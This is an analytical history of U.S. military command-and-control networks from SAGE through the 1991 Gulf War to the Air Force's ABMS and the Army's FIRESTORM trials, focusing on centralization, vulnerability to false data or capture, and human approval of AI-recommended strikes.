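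The difficulty was building a radar that worked over land. The Air Force already flew radar aircraft over the ocean, but echoes from the ground hid targets over land. The Air Defense Command wanted to detect an object of one square meter at 400 miles, while the Tactical Air Command had made a similar request for 200 miles. Air Force engineers suspected that the 400-mile figure came from optimistic contractors and thought it would delay the aircraft by about a year. The formal requirement used 200 miles.

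Experts disagreed about whether an airborne radar could work over land. The Navy and the Air Force's aircraft developers thought it could, but MITRE and the Air Force's electronics developers did not. In October 1963 the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board recommended waiting for a demonstration before committing to the aircraft. The Air Force then put off AWACS until after 1970 and concentrated on the radar, which eventually led to the E-3.

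### The backup closed first

SAGE outlasted BUIC. Two technicians who worked on BUIC gave different dates for its end in recollections that accompany the Burroughs Corporation fact sheet. Robert McClure, who served at a station in Maine, remembered BUIC III being mothballed in 1973, while George Paschetto, at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, dated the phaseout to 1974 and 1975. Both were writing decades later, and the stations may have closed at different times. Mike Loewen worked on the SAGE computer at McChord Air Force Base in Washington State until the Air Force decommissioned it in August 1983.

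SAGE therefore kept running, still vulnerable, for about eight years after its backup, BUIC, had gone. One likely reason is that somebody has to watch the airspace every day, even in peacetime, whereas BUIC mattered only if a war had already destroyed part of SAGE. The Pentagon's researchers had recommended a similar peacetime role for SAGE in 1961.

### A center that still works

No missile ever hit a SAGE center, so the planners tested their ideas about losing one thoroughly, but only on paper. All their fallbacks began with a center that had stopped working. A direction center that an intruder had taken over would still have been working, so under the 1959 plan the defense would have counted as being in its normal condition, and the squadrons and batteries would have kept taking the center's orders.

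Like SAGE's standby machines, BUIC's computers would probably not have detected an altered program that ran without a fault. One computer managed the battle while another ran diagnostic checks, and the two regularly traded places. The system could find a broken memory unit and resume without it after 15 to 30 seconds.

In sectors with two control centers, NORAD proposed connecting every radar to both. If only one center then reported a raid, the staffs would have had a reason to investigate. NORAD was presumably thinking about survival, but the connections would also have made it harder to deceive the defense by corrupting a single center. The Air Defense Command refused because each center was limited to five radars.

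Squadrons that could fight on their own also offered some protection against a captured center, provided that they knew to stop obeying it. After a missile strike, they would have known they were on their own because the radio went silent, but a captured center would have kept sending orders. None of the fallback plans that McMullen describes made anyone responsible for deciding when to ignore those orders.

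## Airborne crews, operations centers and the 1991 attack on Iraq's network

The E-3 AWACS entered service in the late 1970s, about fifteen years after the Air Defense Command first asked for an aircraft that could do a ground center's work. An enemy could not aim a missile at the aircraft months in advance, and the Air Force could fly it to a war on another continent. The E-8 JSTARS, which tracked ground vehicles rather than aircraft, first flew in combat in 1991, against Iraq. That war also showed what happens to a centralized air defense network when an enemy bombs its centers, which SAGE's planners had been able to study only on paper.

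### The crews of the E-3 and E-8

American pilots in Vietnam often had more information than they could use. Colonel Richard Borowski, who flew F-4 fighters, was once listening to an intelligence agency, a controller on an aircraft carrier, the aircraft he was escorting and his own warning equipment when a MiG came up behind him. His wingman's warning was clear on the tape afterward, but Borowski never heard it, and a missile damaged his aircraft. The Mitchell Institute's 2021 history of command and control presents the AWACS as partly an answer to this problem. Specialists aboard would sort the data and pass on only what each fighter crew needed.

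An E-3 typically carried 13 to 19 mission specialists besides its flight crew, and an E-8 carried about 18. On the E-3, surveillance operators maintained the tracks, weapons controllers each directed some of the fighters, and a mission crew commander supervised them all. The E-8's radar could cover 19,000 square miles in a mission and detect targets more than 120 miles away. Its crew picked out the vehicles that mattered and reported them to commanders and strike aircraft.

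Orders reached the fighters mainly by voice, though data links later put tracks and some taskings directly on cockpit displays. A pilot who doubted an order could ask the controller to repeat or explain it, compare it with the fighter's own radar, or reply that the flight could not comply. Other crews on the same frequency would hear the exchange and might catch a mistake, whereas fewer people see a data message sent to a single aircraft. The specialists aboard the E-3 could correct one another's mistakes, but they all used the same radar and computers, so a false track would have appeared on everyone's display.

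In 1991, AWACS crews also shared the authority to release weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) reports that coalition fighters scored 16 of their 38 air-to-air kills with missiles fired from beyond visual range. Before most of the kills, an AWACS crew had cleared the pilot to fire at that range, which meant that the target was hostile and no friendly aircraft was in the way. The pilot still pulled the trigger but could not see what the missile would hit.

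Commanders preferred to give these shots to F-15s. A Navy pilot who fought in the war explained that the Navy's F-14 had no equipment for positively identifying an enemy aircraft at a distance. That suggests F-15 pilots could use their own equipment to check the AWACS crew's identification. It isn't clear how much the rules depended on this check, because security reviewers cut part of the passage about the rules from the published survey. The rules seem to have worked, since no coalition fighter shot down another coalition aircraft.

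On April 14, 1994, two F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS crew was controlling the area and had tracked the helicopters earlier that morning, but nobody in the crew warned the pilots. The pilots flew past to identify the Black Hawks visually and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. Any of the pilots or AWACS crew members could have stopped the attack, but each may have assumed that somebody else had checked the helicopters' identity.

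### How KARI worked

Iraq's air defense network resembled SAGE more than it did an AWACS. The French company Thomson-CSF started building it in the late 1970s, and Iraq declared it fully operational in 1987. The network was called KARI, which is "Irak," the French word for Iraq, spelled backward.

The Air Defense Operations Center in Baghdad made the most important decisions. Below it were four sector operations centers, joined by a fifth in occupied Kuwait by January 1991. Each sector center directed several interceptor operations centers, which guided fighters and assigned targets to missile batteries. Radar stations and human observers at more than 100 posts reported to the interceptor centers. Their reports went up through the layers, and orders came down to the air bases and batteries.

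KARI's builders had prepared for some damage. Modems let each center switch between telephone lines and microwave radio, and the sector and interceptor centers were in hardened shelters. But the builders expected modest raids from Israel to the west or Iran to the east. Coverage toward Saudi Arabia was weak, and a gap between the western and central sectors ran from the Saudi border toward Baghdad. Colonel Mandeep Singh, a veteran air defense gunner, writes in *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* that the network could manage only 20 to 40 hostile aircraft.

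Iraqi fighters also depended heavily on the centers. Their pilots were used to detailed direction from the ground and showed little ability to adapt once a fight began. Most of the Iraqi pilots whom coalition pilots shot down did not react even when an enemy radar locked on to them. An Iraqi interceptor pilot who lost his controller lost most of his information about the battle, while an American pilot who lost contact with an AWACS could usually carry on with the mission.

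### The first night

At 2:38 a.m. on January 17, 1991, U.S. Army and Air Force helicopters attacked a group of radars a few miles inside Iraq, near the middle of the Saudi border, according to the air power history site Balloons to Drones. Singh writes that the attack opened a corridor 30 kilometers wide for the aircraft that followed.

Around Baghdad, the coalition used the network's normal operation against it. F-117 stealth bombers struck first, and then Tomahawk cruise missiles began to arrive. BQM-74 drones followed, which flew like attacking fighter-bombers and looked like them on radar. Behind the drones, two large groups of real fighter-bombers approached the city and fired missiles that home in on radar transmissions, rather than bombing it. When Iraqi crews switched on their radars to engage the raid, they gave these missiles a target.

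The coalition had put a false picture into KARI without accessing an Iraqi computer. Cross-checks between centers, like those NORAD once proposed, would not have exposed the deception, because the drones were actually in the air and every radar in range would have shown much the same raid. An observer close enough to see how small the drones were might have noticed, but they flew at night.

### What the bombing achieved

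Coalition aircraft made more than 630 strikes on parts of KARI during the war, nearly half of them in the first week. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, planners wanted to stop KARI's operations centers from working, whether or not the bombs destroyed them. F-117s dropped two guided bombs on the sector center at Tallil, in southern Iraq, on the first day and one more on the second. They did not attack it again, evidently because there was no intelligence that the center was working again. After the war, American inspectors found that the bombs had never penetrated the center's operations area. The staff had apparently left anyway, as they had at the center in Kuwait.

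The sector center at Kirkuk, in the north, was probably out of action for no more than a few days, yet the coalition lost none of the aircraft it sent from Turkey against northern and central Iraq. The survey also credits attacks on the region's radars and missile batteries for this. The Kirkuk center could still pass messages, but it had less and less to report as the coalition destroyed more radars and reporting posts.

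Singh disputes how well the attack went. Citing a 1997 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, he writes that the first F-117 strikes hit only nine of their 15 assigned air defense targets. Eight of the targets kept operating, and the national center in Baghdad was undamaged. Even so, the network was badly degraded by the end of the second week, when, by his account, only three of 16 interceptor centers were fully operational.

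Much of the dispute is over what to count. The survey focuses mainly on how many coalition aircraft the defenses hit. It reports that radar-guided missiles destroyed or damaged eight aircraft in the first six days and only five in the remaining five weeks. Singh's figures are nearly the same, but he points out that guns and heat-seeking missiles kept hitting aircraft until the end. Neither depended much on KARI, and Iraq's antiaircraft guns mostly fired barrages along preset bearings.

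During the first week the coalition also moved most of its aircraft up to medium altitude, above most of the guns and small missiles. That should have given the larger radar-guided missiles more opportunities, so the drop in hits from them is fairly good evidence that the attack worked, but it doesn't show that losing the centers caused the drop. The survey suggests that intimidation probably did more than destruction at first, because battery crews were afraid to use their radars, but it had no Iraqi records to test this against.

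### How the batteries fought on

Iraqi batteries fired radar-guided missiles until the last days of the war. American planners did not know before the war exactly how the interceptor centers connected to the batteries, and neither account establishes whether a battery needed a center's permission to fire. The firing continued after most of the centers had failed, so either the batteries didn't need permission or they could get it from someone closer.

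Singh describes local networks that ran on telephone lines and field wire. Observers reported approaching aircraft, and a short-range missile unit turned on its radar for about 15 seconds to measure their altitude. Some crews then aimed optically or fired without the radar that normally tracked the target. Singh gives no source for these details, but they fit the survey's report that coalition aircrews judged only about 15 percent of the nearly 480 missiles of these types that Iraq fired in the last four weeks were being guided.

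In the dispute over SAGE, General Mickelsen argued that batteries must be able to fight without their center. Iraq's batteries could do this, but they hit very little. Because the crews worked from their own observers, it would have been as hard for a loyal center to tell them to hold fire as for a captured one to misdirect them.

### The coalition's own hub

The coalition also ran its air war from one main center, in Riyadh, which Iraq never put out of action. Most missions followed plans that the center's staff had fixed in advance, and the Mitchell Institute describes the center's procedures as so outdated that people had to improvise around them.

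The move to medium altitude shows what such a center could command. Heavy fire had persuaded many crews to give up low-level attacks, and Brigadier General Buster Glosson, one of the senior officers in Riyadh, quickly ordered the Air Force units under him to do the same. The change made aircraft with unguided bombs less accurate. The order affected how a large part of the force flew, but it met little resistance because it matched what crews had seen. Crews would presumably have questioned an order to return to low altitude.

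Air Force doctrine called this arrangement centralized control and decentralized execution. One center decided which targets mattered and which units would attack them, and the units worked out how to carry out the attacks. The 1991 victory greatly strengthened support for the idea. In the early 2000s the Air Force designated the air operations center a weapon system, the AN/USQ-163 Falconer.

After 2001, practice moved away from the doctrine. Commanders fighting insurgents badly wanted to avoid killing civilians, and live video from drones let senior officers at headquarters watch individual strikes and direct them. The Mitchell Institute calls this centralized execution and argues that it slowed decisions. It may also have prevented some bad decisions, since more people reviewed each strike beforehand. But those people were often watching the same video, so their judgments were not fully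 independent.

In 2021 the Air Force changed the formula to centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution. A senior commander keeps overall authority, while subordinate commanders can direct operations from other places, including when they lose contact with headquarters.

### Why RAND called it a single point of failure

The year before that revision, Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020) at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the Air Force, examined the operations centers in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*. They called the concentration of systems and staff at one forward facility "a significant vulnerability and single point of failure." The Air Force had seven regional centers and six for particular functions such as airlift, but each region still depended on its own center.

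The centers in Hawaii and Germany, which would run an air war against China or Russia, were in unhardened buildings above ground. Both had backup sites, but Lingel and colleagues expected a significant delay after an attack while someone assessed the damage and handed over control. The attack might also kill the people who knew the region best. The centers relied on commercial hardware and software that intruders could study, and much of the military's long-distance communication went through leased commercial satellites.

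Having thirteen centers gave less protection against bombing than one might expect, and probably more against intrusion. Each had developed into a distinct system with its own procedures and funding, so a flaw in one might not exist in another. But the same differences would make it harder for one center to take over a campaign from another that had been bombed.

The software inside a center was just as uneven, with more than 40 applications on several networks. The two most widely installed were a chat program and ordinary office software, and neither connected to the rest. Staff therefore had to transfer information between programs themselves. This was slow, but it meant that a person handled the data and might have noticed an absurd entry. They probably would not have noticed if an intruder had moved a coordinate by half a mile and it still looked plausible.

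The strongest protection against a false order was the time spent on planning. Each day's missions took about 72 hours to plan, so the staff ran one day's operations while planning the next two. Intelligence analysts developed each target from several sources, commanders and lawyers reviewed it at more than one level, and squadrons received the plan over ten hours before takeoff. Anyone trying to insert a false target would have had to get it past all of these people.

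Targets that appeared during the day skipped much of this. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 79 percent of aircraft aim points were for targets planned outside the regular cycle. Lingel and colleagues note that such missions are riskier, and that a much smaller staff handled them, mostly by hand. They still thought the Air Force would have to work this way far more often, because an enemy could win in 60 hours, before a 72-hour cycle was complete. They wanted machines to exchange the data directly, supervised by a person who could interrupt. That person would have minutes to catch problems that several offices had previously had three days to find.

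## The Advanced Battle Management System takes shape, 2019 to 2022

In April 2019 the U.S. Air Force told Congress that it wanted to shift its battle management from aircraft like the E-3 and E-8 to a network that would connect every sensor to every shooter. The network took the name of a smaller project, the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), and the Air Force spent the next two years designing its parts and testing them in exercises.

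### From one aircraft to the whole force

In *Defense Acquisitions* (2020), its review for Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Air Force began planning ABMS in 2017 to replace the E-3 AWACS. The National Academies committee writes that ABMS began as a replacement for a joint surveillance and radar system, which sounds more like the E-8 JSTARS. Both accounts may be partly right, because the Air Force told Congress in June 2018 that ABMS would eventually do JSTARS's work as well.

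In July 2018 a Pentagon board approved a list of the capabilities ABMS would need, most of them for replacing AWACS. The Air Force then decided this goal was too narrow for the new National Defense Strategy, which called for forces that could fight Russia or China while under attack. It doubted that JSTARS could survive such a war, and in December it canceled the program to replace those aircraft. By November 2019 ABMS had become the Air Force's contribution to CJADC2. But nobody had formally recorded the change of purpose, and the only written requirements were still mainly about replacing AWACS.

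The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) describes ABMS as many programs rather than one. The service put a chief architect in charge instead of the usual program manager, and he split the work into projects of four to six months. Companies would compete often, and the Air Force would keep what worked.

### The combat cloud

The idea of connecting everything predated the program. In April 2014 David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, argued for spreading air operations across many crewed and uncrewed aircraft that shared information over hard-to-jam links. He compared this to cloud computing and called it a "combat cloud," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

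The Air Force adopted the term in March 2016. Williams and Hess (2017) quote its definition of the cloud as "an overarching meshed network for data distribution and information sharing." Every authorized user or platform would both contribute and receive data. Later that year, Deptula's *Evolving Technologies and Warfare in the 21st Century* (2016) proposed organizing military operations around information instead of the separate domains of land, sea and air.

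The 2016 definition mostly concerns the picture of the battlefield. General David Goldfein, who became the Air Force's chief of staff that year, wanted the network to do more. In a passage that the Mitchell Institute quotes, he describes a command system that would automatically match sensors to targets, refine the targets and allocate weapons to them. In SAGE, an operator with a light gun had allocated the weapons. Goldfein's description could mean that the software would only propose a weapon for each target, or that it would also send the order.

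### One target, layer by layer

By early 2020 the Air Force had divided ABMS into 28 development areas, most with names ending in "ONE." The Mitchell Institute's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control powered by Advanced Battle Management Systems*, a set of briefing slides, sorts them into layers, and the National Academies committee explains what many of them were for.

Suppose a ground radar picks up a cruise missile flying toward an American base. Software in the sensor layer, such as openRadarONE, would presumably connect the radar to the network. A service called feedONE would carry the data into the cloud, and dataONE would store it in a standard format that other programs could read. The Air Force built dataONE on an existing library of data about objects in space.

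The processing would happen in cloudONE, a secure cloud for data at several levels of classification. If a base lost its connection, it could fall back on a local copy called edgeONE. crossDomainONE would move data between those levels, so that a gun crew without access to a secret satellite could still use what it detected.

A program called fuseONE would then merge the radar track with data from other sensors. The result would appear in omniaONE, the shared picture of the battle. People could view it on a workstation, tablet or phone, and an AI program called smartONE would highlight information they might want.

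Once someone decided to shoot, the order would go through commandONE, the battle management application. It used an improved version of Link 16, the main tactical data link of the U.S. services. A gateway called gatewayONE would provide a secure two-way path between platforms, and other components would supply the radios, antennas and mesh network. (In a mesh network, each radio can pass on messages for the others, so traffic can go around a broken link.)

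The last layer covered the weapons. In January 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory demonstrated part of this layer with Gray Wolf, an experimental cruise missile. The laboratory collected data from the missiles in flight and sent it over the ABMS network to a digital twin, a computer model of the weapon. It planned to make the exchange run both ways, which might only improve the software for the next missile but could also let someone on the network influence a missile after launch.

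Three of a battle manager's four powers would therefore pass through shared software: the picture through omniaONE, recommendations through smartONE and tasking through commandONE. An intruder in commandONE might be able to send false orders. A false track planted in dataONE might have the same effect, because it would flow into the picture and the recommendations, and an honest officer might then send a wrong order. ABMS was meant to be faster partly because staff would no longer move data between programs by hand, but they would also lose that chance to notice an absurd entry.

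### The demonstrations

The Air Force tested these components in exercises called on-ramps. From December 16 to 18, 2019, Air Force, Army and Navy units practiced defending the United States, using new software and a mesh network to pass urgent information among fighters, destroyers, ground forces and command centers. The National Academies committee reports no shootdown. The Air Force had awarded about $8 million in contracts for gatewayONE, which was meant to let several platforms communicate through government-owned equipment. GAO found that the exercise did not show this and showed only some transfer of data.

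The next on-ramp, from August 31 to September 3, 2020, was much bigger. The Air Force's partners were U.S. Northern Command, which defends North America, and U.S. Space Command (SatNews, 2020). The exercise involved 35 military platforms at 30 locations, according to Space Daily's *Air Force destroys surrogate cruise missile in hypervelocity projectile test*. They included a destroyer in the Gulf of Mexico and fighters, drones, an E-3 and an E-8 flying in different parts of the country.

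The main test took place over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where bombers launched six BQM-167 target drones to stand in for cruise missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Smart’ Bullet Downs Cruise Missile in 2nd ABMS Test* (2020) reports that sensor data reached a converted conference room at Joint Base Andrews, near Washington. Air Force officers there ordered an Army howitzer to fire a guided hypervelocity shell, which brought down one drone. The War Zone's *MQ-9 Reaper, Howitzer, Rocket Toting F-16 All Shoot Down Mock Cruise Missiles* (2020) adds that an MQ-9 drone destroyed another target and an F-16 hit one with a laser-guided rocket.

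In a scripted test at White Sands, an Air Force crew assigned targets to Army batteries, which the Army had fought hard to stop an Air Force center from doing in the 1950s. AI programs combined live data with information about which aircraft were ready and suggested courses of action, but people gave the order to fire.

A Northern Command official said the software was starting to learn how humans liked to respond. This could make its suggestions more useful, but the software could also pick up its commanders' bad habits. Anyone who could feed it false examples of the commanders' choices might be able to change its recommendations.

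During a rehearsal on September 1, the volume of data slowed the military's secret network so much that some feeds ran up to five minutes late. A cruise missile flying at 500 miles an hour would cover about 40 miles in that time. Programmers fixed the problem, but data links in remote areas also failed during the exercise. Company experts sat behind the officers, and a company's programmer could find a fault and quickly send out a patch. This arrangement is sensible for an experiment, but in a war it would also let a contractor change the software while officers were using it to direct weapons.

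Even so, the existing process was slow and would be easy to improve on. At NORAD's headquarters, collecting information about a possible threat took about 12 minutes of telephone calls and chat messages. Someone watching a radar called in what it showed, others typed in what they could see and which aircraft were available, and a colonel heard it all by phone and decided whether the threat was real. A Northern Command official said the data came together only in the colonel's mind. Planning which forces to move took days and relied on PowerPoint slides.

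From September 15 to 25, 2020, the Air Force tested a KC-46 tanker as a command post. In February 2021, it held an exercise with allies at Ramstein Air Base in Germany. According to the National Academies committee, AI helped select the targets to fire on in that exercise. The Air Force canceled the next exercise, in the Pacific, after Congress cut the program's 2021 budget by nearly half.

These exercises are good evidence that one service's sensors and officers can direct another service's weapon. They are much weaker evidence of how well this would work in a war, in which the enemy would choose the targets and attack the network. The September scenario opened with a simulated cyberattack, but Air & Space Forces Magazine doesn't describe anyone trying to send false orders through ABMS itself.

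### What the reviewers found

GAO published its review in April 2020, between the first two exercises. It found that the Air Force had started work without firm requirements, a plan to have the technology ready in time, a cost estimate or an analysis of whether it could afford the system. The draft description of cloudONE, for example, did not specify how much data it should hold, how many people would use it or how fast it should send data. The Pentagon's cost assessment office considered ABMS high-risk and larger in scope than earlier programs of its kind. One of those programs, the Army's Future Combat System, was meant to link 18 crewed and uncrewed systems. The Pentagon canceled it partly because key technologies were not ready.

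GAO also found it unclear who was in charge. The chief architect was responsible for the overall design, but the executives who ran the individual programs kept authority over them. The executive for space programs was already running a data project that fit under cloudONE, and no document established whether the architect could require changes to it.

Goldfein replied that GAO's report lacked classified information and was out of date when it appeared (Insinna, 2020, *Top Air Force general defends Advanced Battle Management System from critical report*). He may have been right about some details, but the Air Force had accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. Nearly three years later, GAO (2023) found that the service had made some progress in documenting its plans but had more to do.

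Starting without fixed requirements was defensible, since the Air Force was still inventing the software. But requirements also set limits. If nobody has specified which units commandONE must be able to task, nobody has ruled any out either, so engineers cannot test whether it can task units it shouldn't.

The National Academies committee was more favorable in its 2022 report. It considered ABMS on track for an unconventional program and welcomed the Air Force's decision to hand it to the Rapid Capabilities Office, which had a good record of building new weapons. But the committee found no single set of fixed requirements and no timeline for delivering particular capabilities. It also had to evaluate a design that the new office was still revising.

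The National Academies committee was more concerned about governance across the services. A team led by the Joint Staff was coordinating CJADC2, but the committee thought the team had too many members and too little power to make the important decisions. No joint body could settle who would command forces from several services or which decisions people should leave to machines. It was also unclear how commanders would decide what to do if the enemy had jammed GPS or broken into the network.

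### Entanglement

The committee also raised a problem that better management might not solve. In a system built from many connected programs, improving one program can make the whole system worse. The National Academies report calls this "strong entanglement," a term from a 2018 paper by Richard Danzig, and applies it to interconnected systems in general. The committee did not test ABMS for the problem.

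Suppose two programs watch for cruise missiles, one using radar and the other using infrared cameras, and the network raises an alarm only if both identify the same object as a missile. Of every 1,000 harmless objects, the radar program mistakes 50 for missiles and the camera program mistakes 40. If their mistakes are unrelated, both programs will be wrong about only about two of these objects, and the network will raise a false alarm for each.

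Engineers then install a better radar program that makes only 30 mistakes per 1,000. But they trained it on the same examples as the camera program, and all 30 of its mistakes are small civilian aircraft that the camera program also misidentifies. The network now raises 30 false alarms instead of two, even though the radar program has improved and the camera program hasn't changed.

Testing each program separately would not reveal this, and testing every combination of 28 components that changed every few months would be hard. Entanglement also makes it less useful to have the two programs check each other for tampering. That check works only while their errors are independent, so an intruder who corrupts the examples they both learned from can fool both.

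### A mesh or a center without a building

Advocates of the combat cloud thought it would remove a weakness that had worried commanders since SAGE, the reliance on central command posts that an enemy could destroy. If a missile destroyed one post, another could take over its work. Goldfein called the combat cloud a mesh network that was "highly resilient and self-healing," and the Mitchell Institute wanted a network with no central points of vulnerability.

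The opposing reading is that shared data, identity checks and software can together act as a command center, even without a building to house them. OTH Journal's *Combat Cloud* (2017) came close to this argument when it warned that execution could become more centralized and that people might be unable to decide anything once they lost their data. Even the Mitchell Institute, which supported the program, complained that the Air Force had not decided where the centers of command and control would be.

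The plans for communications mostly support the advocates. The network used several kinds of radio and data link, edgeONE let a base work without the main cloud, and each command post was meant to be able to use sensors, data and weapons on its own. The tanker exercise also fits this reading. The main weakness in this evidence is that the National Academies committee still had to recommend specific technical requirements for working under jamming or with broken links, which suggests that much of this independence was still a goal in 2021.

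The data plans give the critics more support. Programs at every site would depend on the same standard records in dataONE, so a change to those records could reach all of them. A base could switch to edgeONE if it lost its connection, but edgeONE was not meant as a backup for a working connection that carried false tracks.

The Air Force was moving toward "zero trust," an approach in which every user and program must prove its identity and permissions for each interaction, wherever it is on the network. This makes it harder for an intruder who gets into one computer to reach others. But the committee noted that CJADC2 would need an authorization service that kept permissions up to date for all users, data and platforms. Whoever controlled that service might be able to give an impostor a commander's permissions or lock out the real commander.

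The committee did not think zero trust was mature enough to protect a military command system by itself. It also found that the Pentagon's forthcoming CJADC2 strategy did not address the specific authorities needed to "access and actuate" systems. The committee used that phrase to include applying weapons effects, so the network would check users' permission to fire weapons before anyone had decided who should have it.

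The committee recommended wider use of Kubernetes, an open-source program that runs packaged applications, called containers, across many computers. Kubernetes can manage them all from what the committee calls "a single control plane," but it can also give each site its own controls, and the Air Force had run it aboard a U-2 spy plane and an F-16. Platform One, which supplied approved containers for teams across the Air Force to reuse, is stronger evidence of centralization. A corrupted container could spread from Platform One however many control planes there were, much as a flaw in SAGE's master program could have reached every direction center. Because the Air Force wanted to send out security repairs within minutes, a malicious update could spread that quickly too.

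On this evidence, ABMS used a mesh network for communications, so the advocates were probably right that it would be hard to destroy, but its data, permissions and software were more centralized. A takeover could affect more than the Air Force's own weapons, since the committee expected ABMS to provide secure connections between CJADC2 and the network for commanding nuclear forces. Such a connection would not by itself let anyone launch a nuclear weapon, but false data sent across it could affect what nuclear commanders believed.

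In 2022 a captured ABMS could not have directed most of the American force, partly because the other services were building their own systems. An Army general had said that ABMS could not be the only solution, and the National Academies committee quotes his explanation that other services might be thinking in hundreds while the Army was thinking in thousands. The committee considered the separate systems a serious problem because they might not work together in a war, and it wanted a joint body with the power to make them compatible. Compatibility would let a commander use far more of the force at once, but anyone who gained control of the systems' shared services could do the same.

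## FIRESTORM and Project Convergence, 2020 to 2022

In September 2020, less than three weeks after the Air Force's second ABMS exercise, the U.S. Army showed reporters its own way of connecting sensors to weapons. It had spent five weeks preparing the equipment at Yuma Proving Ground, a weapons range in the Arizona desert, in the first of a yearly series of experiments under the name Project Convergence. Most of the attention went to FIRESTORM, a program that picked a weapon for each target. (The full name is FIRES Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations.)

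A SAGE computer worked out which defenses were within range of a bomber, and an operator chose among them. FIRESTORM also selected the weapon, and a person only had to approve the choice. Engineers in New Jersey had been working on the software for a couple of years, but it was not part of any formal Army program when Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the Yuma trials, learned of it in July 2019.

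The first event was fairly small. *The Army's Project Convergence* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) gives the number of people as about 500, while *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan, 2020), an article for the Army's news service, gives it as more than 800.

### From satellite to cannon

C4ISRNET, a news site on military technology, describes one engagement from beginning to end. Satellites in low orbit photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, in Washington State. The station stood in for TITAN, a system the Army was still developing to process intelligence data.

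An AI program called Prometheus combined the sensor data there and marked what it recognized as targets. An Army official at Yuma said its accuracy was still improving. In some engagements, operators sent a drone to confirm its findings. The targets then appeared on the Tactical Assault Kit, a map program that shows friendly and enemy forces.

FIRESTORM ran inside the Tactical Assault Kit. It recommended a weapon based on the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. It also kept two weapons from firing at the same target unnecessarily, so operators didn't have to sort this out by telephone.

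In this engagement FIRESTORM recommended the Extended Range Cannon Artillery, an experimental long-range howitzer. The operators approved, and the howitzer fired at a target 40 kilometers away. C4ISRNET reports that the steps from identifying the target to sending the order took less time than the shell's flight.

Other engagements began with a drone. A Gray Eagle carried a device called Dead Center, which recognized targets on board, so the drone didn't have to send raw data to a command post first. Fox News describes an engagement in which operators in Washington State found a mock rocket launcher and sent its position to a helicopter at Yuma. The helicopter used a small drone to look for the launcher and passed the details to the howitzer, which hit the launcher from 56 kilometers away.

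The accounts disagree about which program recognized the targets. C4ISRNET credits Prometheus, but Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the U.S. military, reports that FIRESTORM determined that an object was an air defense weapon and gave it priority. Both reports may be partly right. General John Murray, who led Army Futures Command, co-wrote the command's own account, *Project Convergence* (Murray and Hagner, 2021). It describes FIRESTORM as assessing targets and setting their priority, which it could have done after Prometheus recognized them.

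### Who gave the order

Lacdan's article describes FIRESTORM as a system that recommends the best shooters and "tasks the shooters" needed to defeat the enemy. Coffman, quoted in The National Interest's *Firestorm*, similarly says that the program "missions" the weapons. Taken literally, these descriptions mean that FIRESTORM can task shooters as well as recommend them.

Reporters saw a person make the decision to strike. In the engagement Stars and Stripes describes, FIRESTORM recommended a howitzer, a commander decided to strike, and the howitzer's crew fired. Major General John George, whose command oversaw the Army's research laboratory, told Fox News that FIRESTORM did not pull the trigger and that the operator decided which weapon should fire.

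These descriptions probably cover two parts of the same step. The commander approved the recommendation with a few clicks, and the software then sent the order to the weapon. The commander held command authority, although the technical ability to send the order was in the software.

It isn't clear whether FIRESTORM could have sent an order without those clicks. Coffman told reporters that the technology to remove the human existed but that the Army would not use it that way. The clicks may therefore have been required by an Army rule rather than by the software. If so, someone who altered FIRESTORM might have been able to send orders without the commander's approval. The howitzer's crew would still have had to fire, but the order might have looked to them like any other.

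Doug Matty, who directed the Army's AI task force, told Federal News Network that the trials had reduced the operator's "touch time." Instead of following a target through the whole process, the operator touched an icon on the map, looked at a small picture, and classified the object as a threat or left it as unknown.

This check could catch a program that had mistaken a truck for a missile launcher. It would be much less useful if the picture was old or was taken somewhere else, because the operator would see a real launcher and approve a shot at the wrong place. Sending a drone would help, as long as its video reached the operator by a separate route.

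Limits on the network made it harder to give operators more information. Coffman said the Army didn't need to stream video at all times and should instead send something like a tweet, with only the details needed to call for fire. Sending less data leaves room for other messages and gives an enemy fewer radio signals to detect. But the people who receive these short messages get the program's conclusion with little of the evidence for it.

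### How fast it was

The Army's best-known claim about Yuma is that it cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. C4ISRNET defines this as the time between collecting the sensor data and ordering a weapon to engage, and adds that it depended on network quality and the number of relays. Fox News reports 20 seconds only "in some cases," and Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* calls the same figures the decision cycle time.

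None of these definitions includes the flight of the shell, although the Army's original goal seemed to include it. Before the demonstrations, Murray said the test teams would try to see and hit targets in less than 20 seconds (Lacdan, 2020, *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*). A shell would have to average two kilometers per second to reach a target 40 kilometers away in that time, and howitzer shells are much slower. The Congressional Research Service cautiously wrote that the sequence was "supposedly" complete within 20 seconds.

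Two later figures are a little higher. Murray and Hagner write that FIRESTORM took less than 30 seconds to do what takes 10 to 20 minutes in a traditional call for fire, in which soldiers request artillery support. *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021), an article from the military communications association AFCEA, gives 32 seconds, described once as the time to relay data back to soldiers and once as the time to make a decision. The time to make a decision would include a person's judgment, which the time to relay data might leave out.

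Stars and Stripes reports that the engagement it describes took less than a minute, from the satellite spotting an object to the howitzer firing. This interval covers more of the process than the other reported times, so it is probably the best figure for the whole process before impact, though the newspaper doesn't explain who timed it.

Going from 20 minutes to 20 seconds would make the process 60 times as fast, and even going from 10 minutes to one would make it 10 times as fast. But the teams had set up the connections beforehand. Coffman said that passing data from the satellites to the weapons had taken weeks of coding, and the planned format used only two sensors, two shooters and two targets. An army in combat would often have to connect equipment without this preparation.

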